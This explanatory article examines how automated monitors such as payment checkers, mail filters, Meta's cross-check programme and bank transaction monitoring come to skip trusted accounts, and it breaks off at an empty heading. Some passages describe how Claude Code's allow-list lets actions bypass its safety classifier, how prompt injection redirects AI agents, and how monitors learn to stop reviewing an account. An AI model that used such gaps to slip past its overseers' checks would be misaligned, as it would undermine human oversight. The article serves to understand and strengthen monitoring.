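# How automated monitors come to exempt trusted accounts from review

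## What does it mean for a monitor to exempt an account?

An automated monitor examines activity and decides whether to pass it, block it or send it to a reviewer. Banks use monitors to look for fraudulent payments, companies use them to filter email and detect network intruders, and AI developers use one AI system to check the actions of another. Many of these monitors treat some accounts more leniently than others. An administrator can usually mark some senders, suppliers or programs as trusted, and some AI companies relax their filters for customers whose identity they have verified. A monitor can also learn to do this without being told to, from a history in which reviewers nearly always approved the same accounts.

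A monitor exempts an account when, by rule or learned habit, it does not escalate actions that it would escalate if another account took them. Escalating an action means sending it to a human or a stronger automated reviewer, before or after it takes effect. The account is the identity visible to the monitor, such as an email address, a login or a supplier number. It acts on the authority of a principal, which may be a person, an organisation or a software agent. When an administrator sets an exemption, it is usually a standing approval, given once, that the monitor applies to the account's later actions without a new decision.

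A hypothetical payment checker screens 10,000 payments a day from 1,000 accounts. Fifty of the accounts belong to suppliers with standing approval. Each supplier sends 120 payments a day, for a total of 6,000, while the other 950 accounts average about four each. The checker wrongly flags 2% of legitimate payments, and almost every payment is legitimate, so reviewers get about 200 false alerts a day. If the checker is wrong as often about suppliers as about other accounts, exempting the fifty suppliers removes 2% of 6,000, or 120, of those alerts and leaves about 80. This saves reviewers time, but the company then has less information about 60% of its payments. How much less depends on where in the checker the exemption is applied.

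### One payment through the checker

Suppose a supplier's account sends $18,400 to a bank account it has never paid before. Without an exemption, the payment goes through six steps, and an exemption can apply at any of them.

1. The checker logs the payment, with its account, amount, destination and time. An exemption here means that a listed account's payments leave no entry.
2. It scores the payment for risk, say 83 out of 100. For an exempted account it may skip the calculation, or assign a fixed score whatever the account sends. Microsoft does this with email: a message from someone on a user's Safe Senders list skips content filtering and gets a spam confidence level of −1.
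3. It compares the score with a threshold, say 70. The company might set the threshold at 95 for suppliers, so that this payment passes and only an extreme one would not.
4. Since 83 is above 70, the checker escalates the payment. An exemption can divert the alert to an archive that nobody has the job of reading.
5. A reviewer releases the payment or stops it. An exemption can settle the outcome in advance. According to Mimecast's *Email Security*, that company's mail filter still scans the web addresses on a customer's allow list, but the allow rule overrides anything the scan finds.
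6. The checker records the decision. If it writes "released" for exempted payments too, nobody can later tell a payment that a reviewer cleared from one that no reviewer saw. Microsoft's mail filter, Exchange Online Protection (EOP), avoids this: as Microsoft's *Create safe sender lists in EOP* explains, it stamps a code in the header of any message that skipped spam filtering because of an administrator's rule.

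Real monitors divide these steps up differently. Claude Code is a program in which Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes and runs code on a user's computer. In its "auto mode", a classifier stands in for the human who would otherwise approve each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the order of the checks. First, an allow-list passes actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and command patterns that the user has approved. Edits to files inside the project also pass. Everything else goes through a fast yes-or-no filter, and whatever the filter flags gets a slower second check with written-out reasoning. If an action is blocked, Claude can look for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and asks the human. When a monitor exempts an action at the first stage, as the allow-list does here, none of the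 later stages check it.

### What each form destroys

An exemption does the most damage to later investigations when it stops an account's actions from being logged. Microsoft's *Get-MailboxAuditBypassAssociation* describes a setting in Exchange, the company's mail server, that stops the logging of anything an account does in any mailbox. It suggests the setting for trusted accounts that open mailboxes often, to reduce noise in the logs. An older Microsoft guide, *Bypass a user account from mailbox audit logging in Exchange 2013*, adds that administrators cannot limit the bypass to one mailbox. It also tells them to check the list of bypassed accounts regularly, because such an account can delete messages without a log entry. An investigator can therefore find out which accounts had the bypass, but cannot learn from Exchange's audit log what they did with it.

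An account can instead be logged but not scored. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a threat detector called GuardDuty that reads network and activity logs and issues alerts called findings. AWS's *Customizing threat detection with entity lists and IP address lists* explains that GuardDuty issues no findings for addresses on a customer's trusted list, even if they are also on the customer's list of known threats. Mimecast does the reverse and lets a block rule override an allow rule. GuardDuty's trusted list doesn't affect the underlying logs, so a customer who has kept them can analyse them later. The payment company could likewise run six months of supplier payments through its scorer if it became suspicious.

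GuardDuty also has a milder option, the suppression rule, which lets it score activity without escalating it. According to AWS's *Suppression rules in GuardDuty*, the detector still produces findings that match the rule, but it archives them for 90 days and does not forward them to the tools that security staff watch. AWS's *Why didn't GuardDuty generate any finding types after I activated GuardDuty* shows that AWS's support staff prefer this to a trusted address list because customers can still review what they suppressed. However, another GuardDuty feature, which links separate events into a single multi-stage attack, cannot use archived findings. A customer who suppresses a whole class of dull alerts may therefore be removing the middle step of a pattern that GuardDuty would otherwise have detected.

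In the last case, the monitor escalates the action but doesn't block it. The $18,400 payment goes out at once, and a reviewer sees the alert afterwards. The company loses only the chance to prevent the payment. Claude Code has a similar check, although it applies to every helper agent and so exempts none of them. When a helper returns its work to the main agent, the classifier reviews what the helper did. If it finds a problem, it attaches a warning and lets the results through.

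This ranking goes by the evidence that survives rather than the harm done. There is a case for putting evidence first. In *Computer Security in the Real World*, Lampson argued that security outside computers depends more on police than on locks, and that detecting attacks, recovering from them and punishing attackers therefore matter more than prevention. But he also noted that undoing damage does nothing for secrecy. Nobody can recall a leaked customer database the way a bank can sometimes recall a payment, so a company gains little from a late alert beyond knowing that the leak happened.

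Exemptions differ in breadth too. Trend Micro's security software for office computers lets customers approve programs so that its behaviour monitoring allows them, but its file scanner still checks those programs before they run. Similarly, an account watched by several monitors may be exempt from only one of them.

### Permission, blocking and watching

The word "trusted" covers three things that a company can grant separately. Permission to act means the supplier may send payments, perhaps up to a limit. Exemption from being blocked means the checker will not hold a payment the supplier has permission to send. Exemption from being watched means nobody examines the payments or, in the extreme case, nobody can examine them.

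Lampson's paper describes three security mechanisms, which he called the gold standard because each begins with Au, the chemical symbol for gold. Authenticating establishes who made a request; authorizing settles who may do what; and auditing keeps a record so that people can later work out what happened and why. Giving an account permission is part of authorizing, while watching what it does is part of auditing. A monitor's power to block adds to both, because it can stop an authorized account when a particular action looks wrong. The Exchange bypass changes what is audited without changing what is authorized. The account can open the same mailboxes as before, but the audit log will not show which ones it opened.

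An "allow rule" in Claude Code can exempt a command from later review, even if the user meant only to permit it. Anthropic's configuration guide recommends adding one for a command that the user wants to run "without review from now on". By default, Claude Code applies a narrow allow rule before the classifier sees the command, so a rule written for a harmless test command can also pass a destructive option that the user did not foresee. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. Many of those rules were so broad that they permitted almost anything, and auto mode ignores such rules because commands would otherwise skip the classifier entirely. Users can also turn on a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier regardless of their allow rules,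 which adds a short wait each time.

### The "trusted sender" setting

Mail filters can offer both partial and full exemptions. Cloudflare, an internet security company, describes the options available to its customers in *Create allow policies*. "Accept Sender" stops the filter from marking a sender's messages as spam, bulk mail or forged, but the filter still checks them for malicious content. "Trusted Sender" exempts messages from all detections, and the filter doesn't scan their attachments or open their links to see where they lead. Cloudflare says this setting is typically used for phishing simulations, the fake scam emails that companies send to train their staff, but an administrator can apply it to any sender.

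The administrator can also apply the exemption to many senders at once. According to Cloudflare's *Allow policies*, a policy can name one address, a mail server, a whole domain or a text pattern, and a policy that names a server covers every address sending from it. Customers can upload policies as a file with a true-or-false "Trusted Sender" column. Entering "true" for a large supplier's domain turns off attachment scanning for mail from every employee of that supplier, and from anyone who breaks into one of their mailboxes. Cloudflare recommends also checking that each message came from the domain it claims, but this check is optional, and without it forged mail may skip scanning too. Cloudflare advises against any allow policy for services such as PayPal and DocuSign when a company receives their mail but does not use them internally, because the policy would open a "security gap".

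Microsoft's filter quarantines malware and high-confidence phishing even when the sender is on a safe-sender list, except for malware sent to special mailboxes that security teams use. Customers cannot turn this protection off. But the allowed-sender list, the type of list Microsoft recommends least, skips protection against spam, forged senders and ordinary phishing. Users can also exempt senders without an administrator. Practical 365's *The Hidden Caveat of Safe Senders* describes a chief executive who had added an address to a personal safe-sender list because one marketing email had once landed in spam. The filter still scores exempted mail before delivering it, so an administrator with the right licence can later list the messages that reached inboxes this way and the type of threat the filter detected in each.

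### The account and the principal

All of these settings apply to an account, but the reasons for trust concern the principal behind it. Older writing on computer security does not always separate the two. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* uses "principal" for the entity inside the computer that receives authorizations, which is closer to an account than to the person behind it. It also allows several people to share a principal, so an approval earned by one covers the rest. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) pointed out that a system guarding a resource needs a trustworthy way to identify the source of each request. Lampson describes the link as one principal "speaking for" another. A standing approval rests on the assumptions that the account still speaks for the supplier and that the supplier still deserves the approval. Either assumption can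 fail, commonly in one of four ways.

The most familiar is takeover, in which someone steals a password or breaks into a mailbox. Microsoft advises against safe-sender lists partly because a sender whom the user rightly trusts "can still be compromised". Checking that a message came from the supplier's real domain exposes a forger, but not an intruder writing from the supplier's real mailbox.

Sometimes a trusted principal becomes untrustworthy. An employee takes a bribe, or a supplier in financial trouble starts to pad its invoices. Lampson remarked that bribing an insider is very often the easiest way into a system. The reason for trusting the principal is then gone, but identity checks won't detect this because the right principal is still using the account.

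A software agent can be manipulated while its credentials and its program stay the same. Lampson's paper listed bad instructions given to "good but gullible programs" among the basic vulnerabilities, and noted that such instructions can pass through several of these programs in turn. In prompt injection, the modern version, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or a file, and an AI agent that reads them abandons its user's task for the attacker's. Anthropic checks helper agents both when they receive work and when they return it, because an agent that was harmless at the start may have read hostile instructions along the way.

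An account can also stay exempt after its purpose has ended. A supplier's account may still be on the list after the contract expires, and whoever finds the old login inherits the approval. An approved network address may pass to a different machine, which then inherits the approval without any break-in. Microsoft tells administrators to review their lists of allowed addresses regularly and delete the entries they no longer need. Lampson argues that such entries survive because people notice at once when they have too little access to do their work, but too much access goes unnoticed until an audit or an attack.

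## Why do people configure monitors to skip trusted accounts?

When an account almost never does anything wrong, nearly every alert about it is false. This is the main reason to exempt trusted accounts, and it is a good one for a company with few reviewers.

### What an alert about a trusted supplier is worth

Suppose that, at the hypothetical payment company, 1 in 100,000 payments from the trusted suppliers is bad, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the rest. The checker catches 90% of bad payments and, as before, wrongly flags 2% of good ones, whoever sends them. Bayes' rule, which shows how far a piece of evidence should change a probability, gives the chance that a flagged payment really is bad:

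P(bad, given a flag) = 0.9p ÷ (0.9p + 0.02(1 − p))

Here p is the share of payments that are bad, so 0.9p is the share that are bad and flagged, and 0.02(1 − p) is the share that are good but flagged. The probability that a flagged payment is bad is 0.00045 for the suppliers, or about 1 in 2,200, and 0.043 for the other accounts, or about 1 in 23. The checker is equally accurate for both groups, and a flag always multiplies the odds that a payment is bad by 45 (0.9 divided by 0.02). The results differ because the suppliers' odds start out a hundred times lower.

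| | Trusted suppliers | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Payments a day | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Bad payments a day | 0.06 | 4 |
| Bad payments flagged a day | 0.054 | 3.6 |
| Good payments flagged a day | 120 | 80 |
| Alerts per bad payment found | about 2,200 | about 23 |

Exempting the suppliers would eliminate their false alerts, but every 18 or 19 days the company would miss a bad payment that the checker would have flagged. If each alert takes $10 of a reviewer's time, finding a bad payment costs about $230 on average among the other accounts and about $22,000 among the suppliers. At that average, catching a fraudulent supplier payment of $18,400 would cost the company more than losing the money.

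False alerts also harm the accounts themselves. If the checker holds every payment it flags, it delays about 2,200 legitimate supplier payments for each bad one it stops. A supplier that can't pay its staff on time because of a delay will complain and may take its business elsewhere.

Reviewers who see mostly false alerts may also start to read them less carefully, which is called alert fatigue. Reviewers find 0.054 bad payments a day through supplier alerts and 3.6 through alerts about the other accounts. If the extra 120 false alerts make them miss just 1.5% of the bad payments among the other accounts, those misses cancel out the bad payments found through supplier alerts. If they miss more than that, the company would catch more fraud in total by exempting the suppliers. This assumes that the company can't hire more reviewers.

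The company could raise the alert threshold for suppliers instead of exempting them. Suppose that at a threshold of 95, the checker flags only 1 in 5,000 good payments and still catches 40% of bad ones. Supplier alerts would then fall from 120 a day to about one, and about 1 in 51 of them would be correct. The company would get nearly all of the saving from an exemption and keep some chance of catching a fraud.

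The figure of 1 in 100,000 is also a past average across fifty suppliers. One supplier may be much worse than the others, and a full exemption removes the alerts that would show which one.

### Meta's cross-check programme

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had a similar problem with false alerts on a much larger scale. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post, published its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* in 2022. The opinion reports that Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its content rules. Even at 99% accuracy, that would mean a million mistakes a day. Some of those remove posts that break no rule. The Board had already dealt with cases in which Meta removed a post about breast cancer symptoms and a news outlet's report on the Taliban.

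Cross-check was meant to prevent such errors for selected accounts. When Meta's systems or reviewers flagged an ordinary user's post, Meta would usually remove it or cover it with a warning. When they flagged a post from a listed account, Meta left it up and sent it to a regional team. If that team agreed that the post broke the rules, it went to a specialist team that could make exceptions, such as for newsworthy posts. Hard cases could go on to lawyers, policy staff and the company's leaders. A post could go through five reviews, counting the first flag. If any reviewer decided that it broke no rule, the process ended and the post stayed up.

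That procedure prevents wrongful removal much better than it prevents wrongful leniency. Suppose four reviewers look at a rule-breaking post after the first flag, and each has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly clearing it. If their mistakes are independent, about a third of such posts will stay up.

Cross-check therefore exempted accounts from immediate blocking and gave their flagged posts more human attention than anyone else's, but that attention came late. Meta told the Board that a final decision took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for posts from the United States. One post spent 222 days in the queue. Meta also said that posts get most of their views while they are new, so removing one after a week prevents little of the harm.

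The best-known example is the Brazilian footballer Neymar. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that he had posted intimate images of another person without consent. According to press reports, the video stayed up for more than a day, and an internal review counted 56 million views. Meta blamed a backlog. It later told the Board that it had removed the content but had not imposed the normal penalty of disabling the account.

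Meta also had a small number of full exemptions, which it called "technical corrections", that automatically cancelled nearly any attempt to enforce a particular rule against a particular account. Meta applied about a thousand a day, mainly for spam and impersonation rules. It gives the example of reputable publishers whose frequent posting sets off its spam detector. This resembles the case of the trusted supplier, because the company knows why the alerts are wrong and exempts the account only from the rule that produces them.

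#### Who was on the list

Meta listed accounts in six categories:

- government and civic figures
- people involved in major world events
- media organisations, businesses and creators, including advertisers
- accounts that Meta had often penalised by mistake
- accounts that posed a legal risk
- accounts whose content was already under review

A business could qualify by spending or generating enough money on Meta's services. Meta also considered how senior an executive would have to deal with the consequences of a mistake, and gave its most sensitive label to accounts whose complaints could reach the chief executive. About 20% of listed accounts were from the United States and Canada, where 9% of Facebook's monthly users lived. Meta had a team to make sure eligible government officials were enrolled, but no comprehensive system for finding journalists or human rights defenders. The Board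 never saw the names on the list because Meta said sharing them would break privacy law.

The Bayes argument would justify the list if flags on these accounts were nearly always wrong. Meta's main measure of success was the "overturn rate", the share of flagged posts that later reviewers found to break no rule. For listed accounts, it ranged from 30% to 90% in different periods. Reviewers therefore upheld 10% to 70% of these flags, whereas fewer than 1 in 2,000 were correct for the hypothetical suppliers. The true share of flagged posts that broke a rule may have been higher, since reviewers may have been lenient with powerful users. The Oversight Board found no sign that Meta checked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than its ordinary ones.

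Meta had a better way of finding wrong flags. From 2021 it also used an algorithm to pick posts from any user for a second review, taking into account how likely the flag was to be wrong and how many people would probably see the post. Reviewers overturned about 80% of the flags they reviewed this way in early 2022 and 70% that spring, a steadier rate than for listed accounts. But they had to review posts from listed accounts first, and if nobody reached one of the algorithm's picks within two to four days, Meta applied the original penalty. It therefore penalised many ordinary users for posts that were probably fine, while its reviewers worked through posts from celebrities and advertisers.

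#### What the Board asked for and what Meta did

Some Meta employees had doubts about the programme before the Board did. In internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* published in 2021, staff called the company's "whitelisting" "not publicly defensible". The Journal also reported that listed users had 24 hours to edit or delete a post before any penalty. Earlier that year, the Board had asked Meta about cross-check while reviewing the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts. It concluded that Meta had not been "fully forthcoming" in its answers.

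Meta told the Board that avoiding wrongful removals generally mattered more than limiting views of rule-breaking posts, because of "the perception of censorship". In its 2022 opinion, the Board agreed that Meta needed some way to prevent wrongful removals and did not ask it to abolish the lists. But the Board concluded that Meta had designed the programme mainly around business concerns, although Meta had presented it as a protection for vulnerable voices. The Board wanted Meta to prioritise journalists, human rights defenders and others whose speech mattered to the public over business partners.

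Meta accepted 11 of the Board's 32 recommendations in full and 15 in part, refused five and promised to study one. It committed to clearing the backlog, and said it already removed some extremely serious content before the extra review was finished. It also agreed to publish the number of accounts with technical corrections each year and to search for unintended exemptions. It refused to mark listed accounts publicly, saying this would attract attackers and false reports. It also refused to publish how many views rule-breaking posts had collected while they waited for review, the figure outsiders would most need to judge the programme's harm.

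Meta has kept the list. It renamed the programme Secondary Sensitive Entity Review in April 2024 and treated it as ongoing in its October 2024 update.

### HSBC and TD Bank

At two banks, the exemptions covered whole classes of activity, so criminals could exploit them without hijacking a trusted account. They could use the banks as customers, or through people who opened accounts for them, while most of the money passing through went unmonitored.

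American law requires banks to look for signs of money laundering and report them. HSBC Bank USA, the American arm of the British banking group, had an automated system that flagged wire transfers based on their size and the customer's type and location. The bank sorted countries into four risk categories (standard, medium, cautionary and high). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2012), which HSBC accepted as accurate, says the bank "knowingly set the thresholds" from 2006 to 2009 so that the system skipped customers in standard-risk and medium-risk countries, unless the bank had classed them as high risk for another reason. Over those four years, the system skipped more than $200 trillion of the more than $300 trillion in wire transfers.

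HSBC's American bank kept Mexico in its lowest risk category until May 2009, although the State Department had named the country a main concern for money laundering in 2000. Because of that rating, the bank's automated monitoring system did not review more than 316,000 transfers from HSBC Mexico, worth over $670 billion. The bank also bought over $9.4 billion in cash from HSBC Mexico between 2006 and 2008. It had stopped monthly checks on cash from sister companies in July 2006, a few weeks after the Treasury warned banks about drug money smuggled into Mexico as cash.

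HSBC Mexico also benefited from belonging to the same group as HSBC Bank USA. The American bank's written policy was not to investigate sister companies, though the law required it to investigate every foreign bank that held an account with it. The parent group knew that HSBC Mexico's own controls were poor but didn't tell the American bank. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *HSBC Holdings Plc. and HSBC Bank USA N.A. Admit to Anti-Money Laundering*, those controls had made HSBC Mexico "the preferred financial institution for drug cartels and money launderers". At least $881 million in drug proceeds passed through HSBC Bank USA. The group forfeited $1.256 billion and agreed to pay $665 million in civil penalties.

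The HSBC figures show how a class can look safe on average even if one member is much riskier. Investigators traced $881 million in drug money, or about $4 for every $1 million of the $200 trillion in unreviewed transfers. If all of it came through HSBC Mexico, the rate there was about $1,300 for every $1 million, roughly 300 times higher. The comparison is rough because investigators could count only the drug money they had traced, but it illustrates why a low average is a poor reason to exempt everyone in a class.

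Cost explains much of the neglect. The U.S. Department of Justice found that the bank had cut resources for anti-money-laundering work to save money and increase profits, and that from 2007 executives told the bank's anti-money-laundering department to freeze staffing. In early 2008, four employees were reviewing 13,000 to 15,000 wire alerts a month, which is more than 150 per person per working day, or about three minutes each. Exemptions are supposed to make this workload manageable, but the bank had already exempted two-thirds of its transfers by value and still had far more alerts than its staff could read properly. By the time of the settlement, about 430 people were reviewing alerts.

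TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, left a larger share of its activity unmonitored. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to fail to maintain an adequate monitoring programme. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024), the bank's automated system covered only about 8% of transaction volume. It omitted most cheques, many other payment types and all domestic automated clearinghouse transfers, which Americans use for wages and bills. About $18.3 trillion went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. These exclusions had little to do with trust in particular customers, since the system ignored domestic clearinghouse transfers regardless of who sent them.

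The Justice Department's summary of the case, also titled *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*, describes the exclusions as intentional. Senior executives wanted a convenient "customer experience" and enforced what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", under which no department's budget was supposed to rise from year to year. Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. The exclusions can't explain all of this, because one launderer bribed staff with gift cards and made huge cash deposits at branches, and the bank failed to name him in more than 500 of the reports it filed on his transactions. Separately, FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives such reports, found that TD had failed to report about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions.

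### How exemption lists grow

Lists of exempt accounts are likely to grow because people have more reason to add accounts than to remove them. When a monitor blocks an important customer, the customer complains, and whoever manages the relationship wants the account on the list. No one pushes in the same way for an account to be removed, and the employee who removes it risks being blamed for the next false alarm. Exempt accounts also stop producing alerts, so the list looks the same whether or not it includes a fraudster. For example, nothing would ordinarily prompt the chief executive who exempted a sender over one marketing email to delete the entry.

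Meta's programme fits the first part of this explanation well. Government officials had a team to enrol them and business partners had contacts inside the company, while journalists and activists who lacked a sponsor were the most likely to be left out. Different teams also gave the same account different technical corrections, and Meta admitted that some accounts ended up protected from a wide range of penalties, although no one had decided that they should be.

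The evidence from Meta on removals is more mixed. The company set general criteria for adding and removing accounts only in the second quarter of 2022, after the press had exposed the programme. Most labels now expire after a year, but those for government and civic figures have no default expiry date. Meta refused to make repeated violations alone enough to remove an account from the list. It also refused to require a second employee to approve additions, because of the staff time this would take. But it does remove some accounts promptly, such as that of an athlete listed for the Tokyo Olympics, and it had only four active technical corrections left by September 2022.

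The two banks fit the explanation less well. Neither bank's exclusions required a customer request. They covered more money as the banks' business grew, and TD added no new monitoring scenarios from 2014 to 2022 even as it introduced new products. The exclusions also lasted despite warnings. HSBC's compliance officers and executives knew of years of public warnings about Mexico. At TD, regulators, internal auditors and outside consultants raised concerns about the monitoring system, and the U.S. Department of Justice charged that senior executives knew of the gaps. The banks kept the exclusions because they did not want to spend the money needed to remove them.

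In all three cases, the largest known reforms came after regulators, prosecutors or journalists intervened. That may make companies look worse at correcting themselves than they are, because a bank that quietly closed a gap in its monitoring is unlikely to appear in a criminal case.

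## How does a monitor learn to pass trusted accounts?

At Meta and the two banks, people decided what the monitor would skip. A monitor that learns from data can end up skipping trusted accounts without anyone deciding that it should. This can happen through the inputs to its risk score, reviewers' past dismissals, or its record of what is normal for each account.

### Identity and history in the risk score

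A risk score can combine facts about an action with facts about the account that took it. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of tools that sort security alerts, lists a user's privileges, the user's recent activity, and analysts' past decisions among the tools' inputs.

Suppose the payment company's checker gives the $18,400 payment 83 points for its size and unfamiliar destination, then subtracts 20 because the supplier has ten years of payments with no known fraud. The score of 63 is below the threshold of 70, so the payment passes. The same payment from a new account would go to a reviewer. Nobody has put the supplier on an exemption list, so an administrator would find no entry to delete. Removing the account's name from the inputs may not end the exemption either, because the account's age, usual bank and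 usual payment times can identify it almost as well.

Developers include this information because it improves detection. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested language models that decide whether an analyst should see a security alert. One model caught 30% of attacks when it had tables describing the identities involved, but only 21% without them, at the same number of false alarms. Some of that improvement may arise because knowing who owns an account can also make an action look more suspicious.

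### Learning from dismissed alerts

Reviewers' decisions can also change what the monitor flags. Abnormal AI's *Automated Repeat False Positive Prevention in Account Takeover Protection* (2025) describes how the security company's customers can turn a dismissed account-takeover alert into a suppression rule. A customer who marks the alert as an incorrect detection can safelist a location, network address or VPN connection for that user for several months. Customers get the same options when they mark the cause as undetermined, so they can suppress the next alert without knowing whether the last one was correct.

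A developer can instead use past dismissals as training labels, which the survey of alert screening calls common. *CORTEX* (2025) gives the example of AACT, which imitates analysts' actions to close harmless alerts and escalate critical ones. These labels record only what the analyst decided, so an analyst who phones the supplier before closing an alert produces the same label as one who closes it after a glance. At the payment company, only about 1 in 2,200 supplier alerts is correct, so a model could dismiss all of them and still agree with perfectly careful reviewers more than 99.9% of the time.

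An analyst's decision can also cover many alerts at once. DeepCASE, another system in the survey, groups similar sequences of events so that analysts can label whole groups, which cut their workload by about 90% in its evaluation. If analysts wrongly dismiss a group, every later alert that falls into it can be dismissed too.

### A baseline that moves with the account

Monitors that look for unusual behaviour often compare an account's activity with its own past. They have to update this baseline, or a supplier whose business doubled would set off alerts indefinitely.

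Suppose an account normally sends one payment of $2,000 a day. The checker keeps a moving average in which the newest payment counts for 10%, and it flags any payment more than 50% above the average. Someone who always sends 40% more than the average will raise it by 4% a day. The first payment is $2,800 and the fiftieth is about $19,100, and the checker flags none of them. Each payment raises the average used to check the next one, although no reviewer has looked at it. Destinations can also become familiar this way, after a single payment.

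According to the survey, developers use drift detectors, which check a model's output for changes and trigger retraining. Retraining helps when customers' honest behaviour has changed. But if the developer retrains the model on recent payments that nobody reviewed, the model will learn to treat the larger amounts as normal.

### How 191 clean reviews end all review

A simple example shows how a monitor's sensible decisions can add up to a permanent exemption. Suppose letting a bad action through is 200 times as bad as having to review an action. The monitor estimates the chance that an account's next action is bad, and escalates the action for review if that chance is at least 1 in 200, or 0.5%. Reviewers always recognise a bad action, and the monitor finds out about bad actions only through their reviews.

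For a new account, the monitor starts from a Beta(1,9) prior. A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a rate, and this one is equivalent to having already seen ten actions, one of them bad. Its average is 1/10. Each bad action that a reviewer finds adds 1 to the first number, and each clean review adds 1 to the second. After n clean reviews the distribution is Beta(1, 9+n), and the estimated chance of a bad action is

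1 ÷ (10 + n)

| Clean reviews so far | Estimated chance that the next action is bad | Expected loss from passing it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20 | Review |
| 90 | 1% | 2 | Review |
| 190 | 0.5% | 1 | Review |
| 191 | 0.4975% | 0.995 | Pass |

The 191st review is the last. A supplier that sends 120 payments a day would reach it on its second day. The monitor passes the next payment without checking whether it was good, so the estimate stays at 1/201 and every later payment passes too. If someone steals the supplier's password on the third day and sends a thousand fraudulent payments, the estimate will still be 1/201. A single bad payment among the first 191 would have kept reviews going until at least the 391st payment.

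The monitor's arithmetic is correct, but it weighs each review only against the loss from the next action. After 191 clean reviews, its distribution still implies a 37% chance (0.995 to the power of 200) that the account's rate of bad actions is above 0.5%. Further reviews could reveal such a rate and improve every later decision. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (Grant and Leslie, 2021) describes the choice as a trade-off between short-term accuracy and long-term information. A monitor that counted the value of information would continue reviewing for longer.

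The calculation also assumes that the account's rate of bad actions never changes, so a clean review from ten years ago counts as much as one from yesterday. If the monitor gave old reviews less weight, its estimate would drift back towards 10% and reviews would eventually resume.

### One-sided feedback

A monitor gets one-sided feedback because it learns whether an action was harmful only if the action was reviewed. The standard mathematical model comes from *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000). A learner judges a series of items as good or bad and finds out whether it was right only about the items it accepts, as if it had to bite into an apple to know whether it was rotten. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) describes a version that fits a monitor better, in which an inspector tastes every apple before throwing it away but learns nothing about those sent to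 market. Tasting an apple corresponds to reviewing an action, and sending an apple to market corresponds to passing an action.

How much does the missing feedback cost? Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the original result. Take a learner that finds out the answer every time, and suppose that it wrongly flags at most M₊ harmless actions and wrongly passes at most M₋ harmful ones. Long and colleagues showed how to convert it into a learner with one-sided feedback whose expected number of mistakes over T actions is at most

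M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

If M₊ is 10 and M₋ is 4, the learner with full feedback makes at most 14 mistakes however long it runs. With one-sided feedback, the limit is 410 mistakes in 10,000 actions and 4,010 in a million. This limit keeps growing, but as a share of actions it falls from 4.1% to 0.4%.

The square root comes from random checks. Suppose the monitor reviews a random share q of the actions it would otherwise pass. This causes up to qT needless reviews. Each of the M₋ errors lasts for about 1/q harmful actions before a random review catches one, so the monitor misses about M₋/q harmful actions in total. The sum of these two counts is smallest when q is √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T × M₋). In the example with 10,000 actions, q is 2%, which gives 200 needless reviews and 200 missed harmful actions. The Beta monitor makes no random checks, so nothing limits how long its error can last.

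Raman and colleagues also show which problems become harder with one-sided feedback. Suppose exactly one kind of payment is fraudulent, and the monitor must learn which. With full feedback, it can pass everything until its first mistake reveals the fraudulent kind. With one-sided feedback, its mistakes can grow with the square root of T, because it learns nothing from the payments it passes. If every kind of payment except one were fraudulent, it could flag everything and find the exception after one mistake, even with one-sided feedback. Trusted accounts resemble the harder case, because nearly everything they do is harmless.

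When no rule fits the data perfectly, researchers measure regret, the number of mistakes a learner makes beyond those of the best fixed rule in hindsight. Raman and colleagues proved that regret under one-sided feedback also grows roughly with the square root of T, provided the set of possible rules is not too complex. But low regret is a weak guarantee against a compromised account. Suppose an account sends 10,000 good payments and then, after a takeover, 100 bad ones. Always passing the account causes 100 mistakes and always flagging it causes 10,000, so a monitor that passed every payment would have zero regret against the better of these two rules despite missing the entire attack.

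#### Recent work

*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) showed that a learner can do nearly as well without randomness, by choosing its checks according to a fixed procedure. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) let the learner choose the order in which it judges a batch of cases. For some problems, mistakes then grow only with the logarithm of the number of cases, or stop growing. When no rule fits perfectly, regret still grows with roughly the square root of the number of cases. Reviewers working through a backlog could choose their order, but a checker that must decide on each payment as it arrives could not.

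One-sided feedback can also mislead a system that never stops reviewing. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) simulated an insurer that investigates the claims its model rates most likely to be fraudulent. Each claim had two characteristics, and the insurer had to learn how strongly each one predicted fraud. In 50 runs of 1,000 investigations, it always chose claims with both characteristics at their maximum. The investigations showed the combined effect of the two characteristics but not the separate effect of each, so the insurer's estimates settled on wrong values.

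The estimates settled on the true values when the insurer chose claims at random, with more suspicious claims more likely to be chosen. Revelas and colleagues have not proved that this always works. They also found that Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing learning against immediate results, was slow to learn about low-risk claims because it seldom investigated them. Payments from trusted suppliers would be in the low-risk group.

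### The same loop in policing

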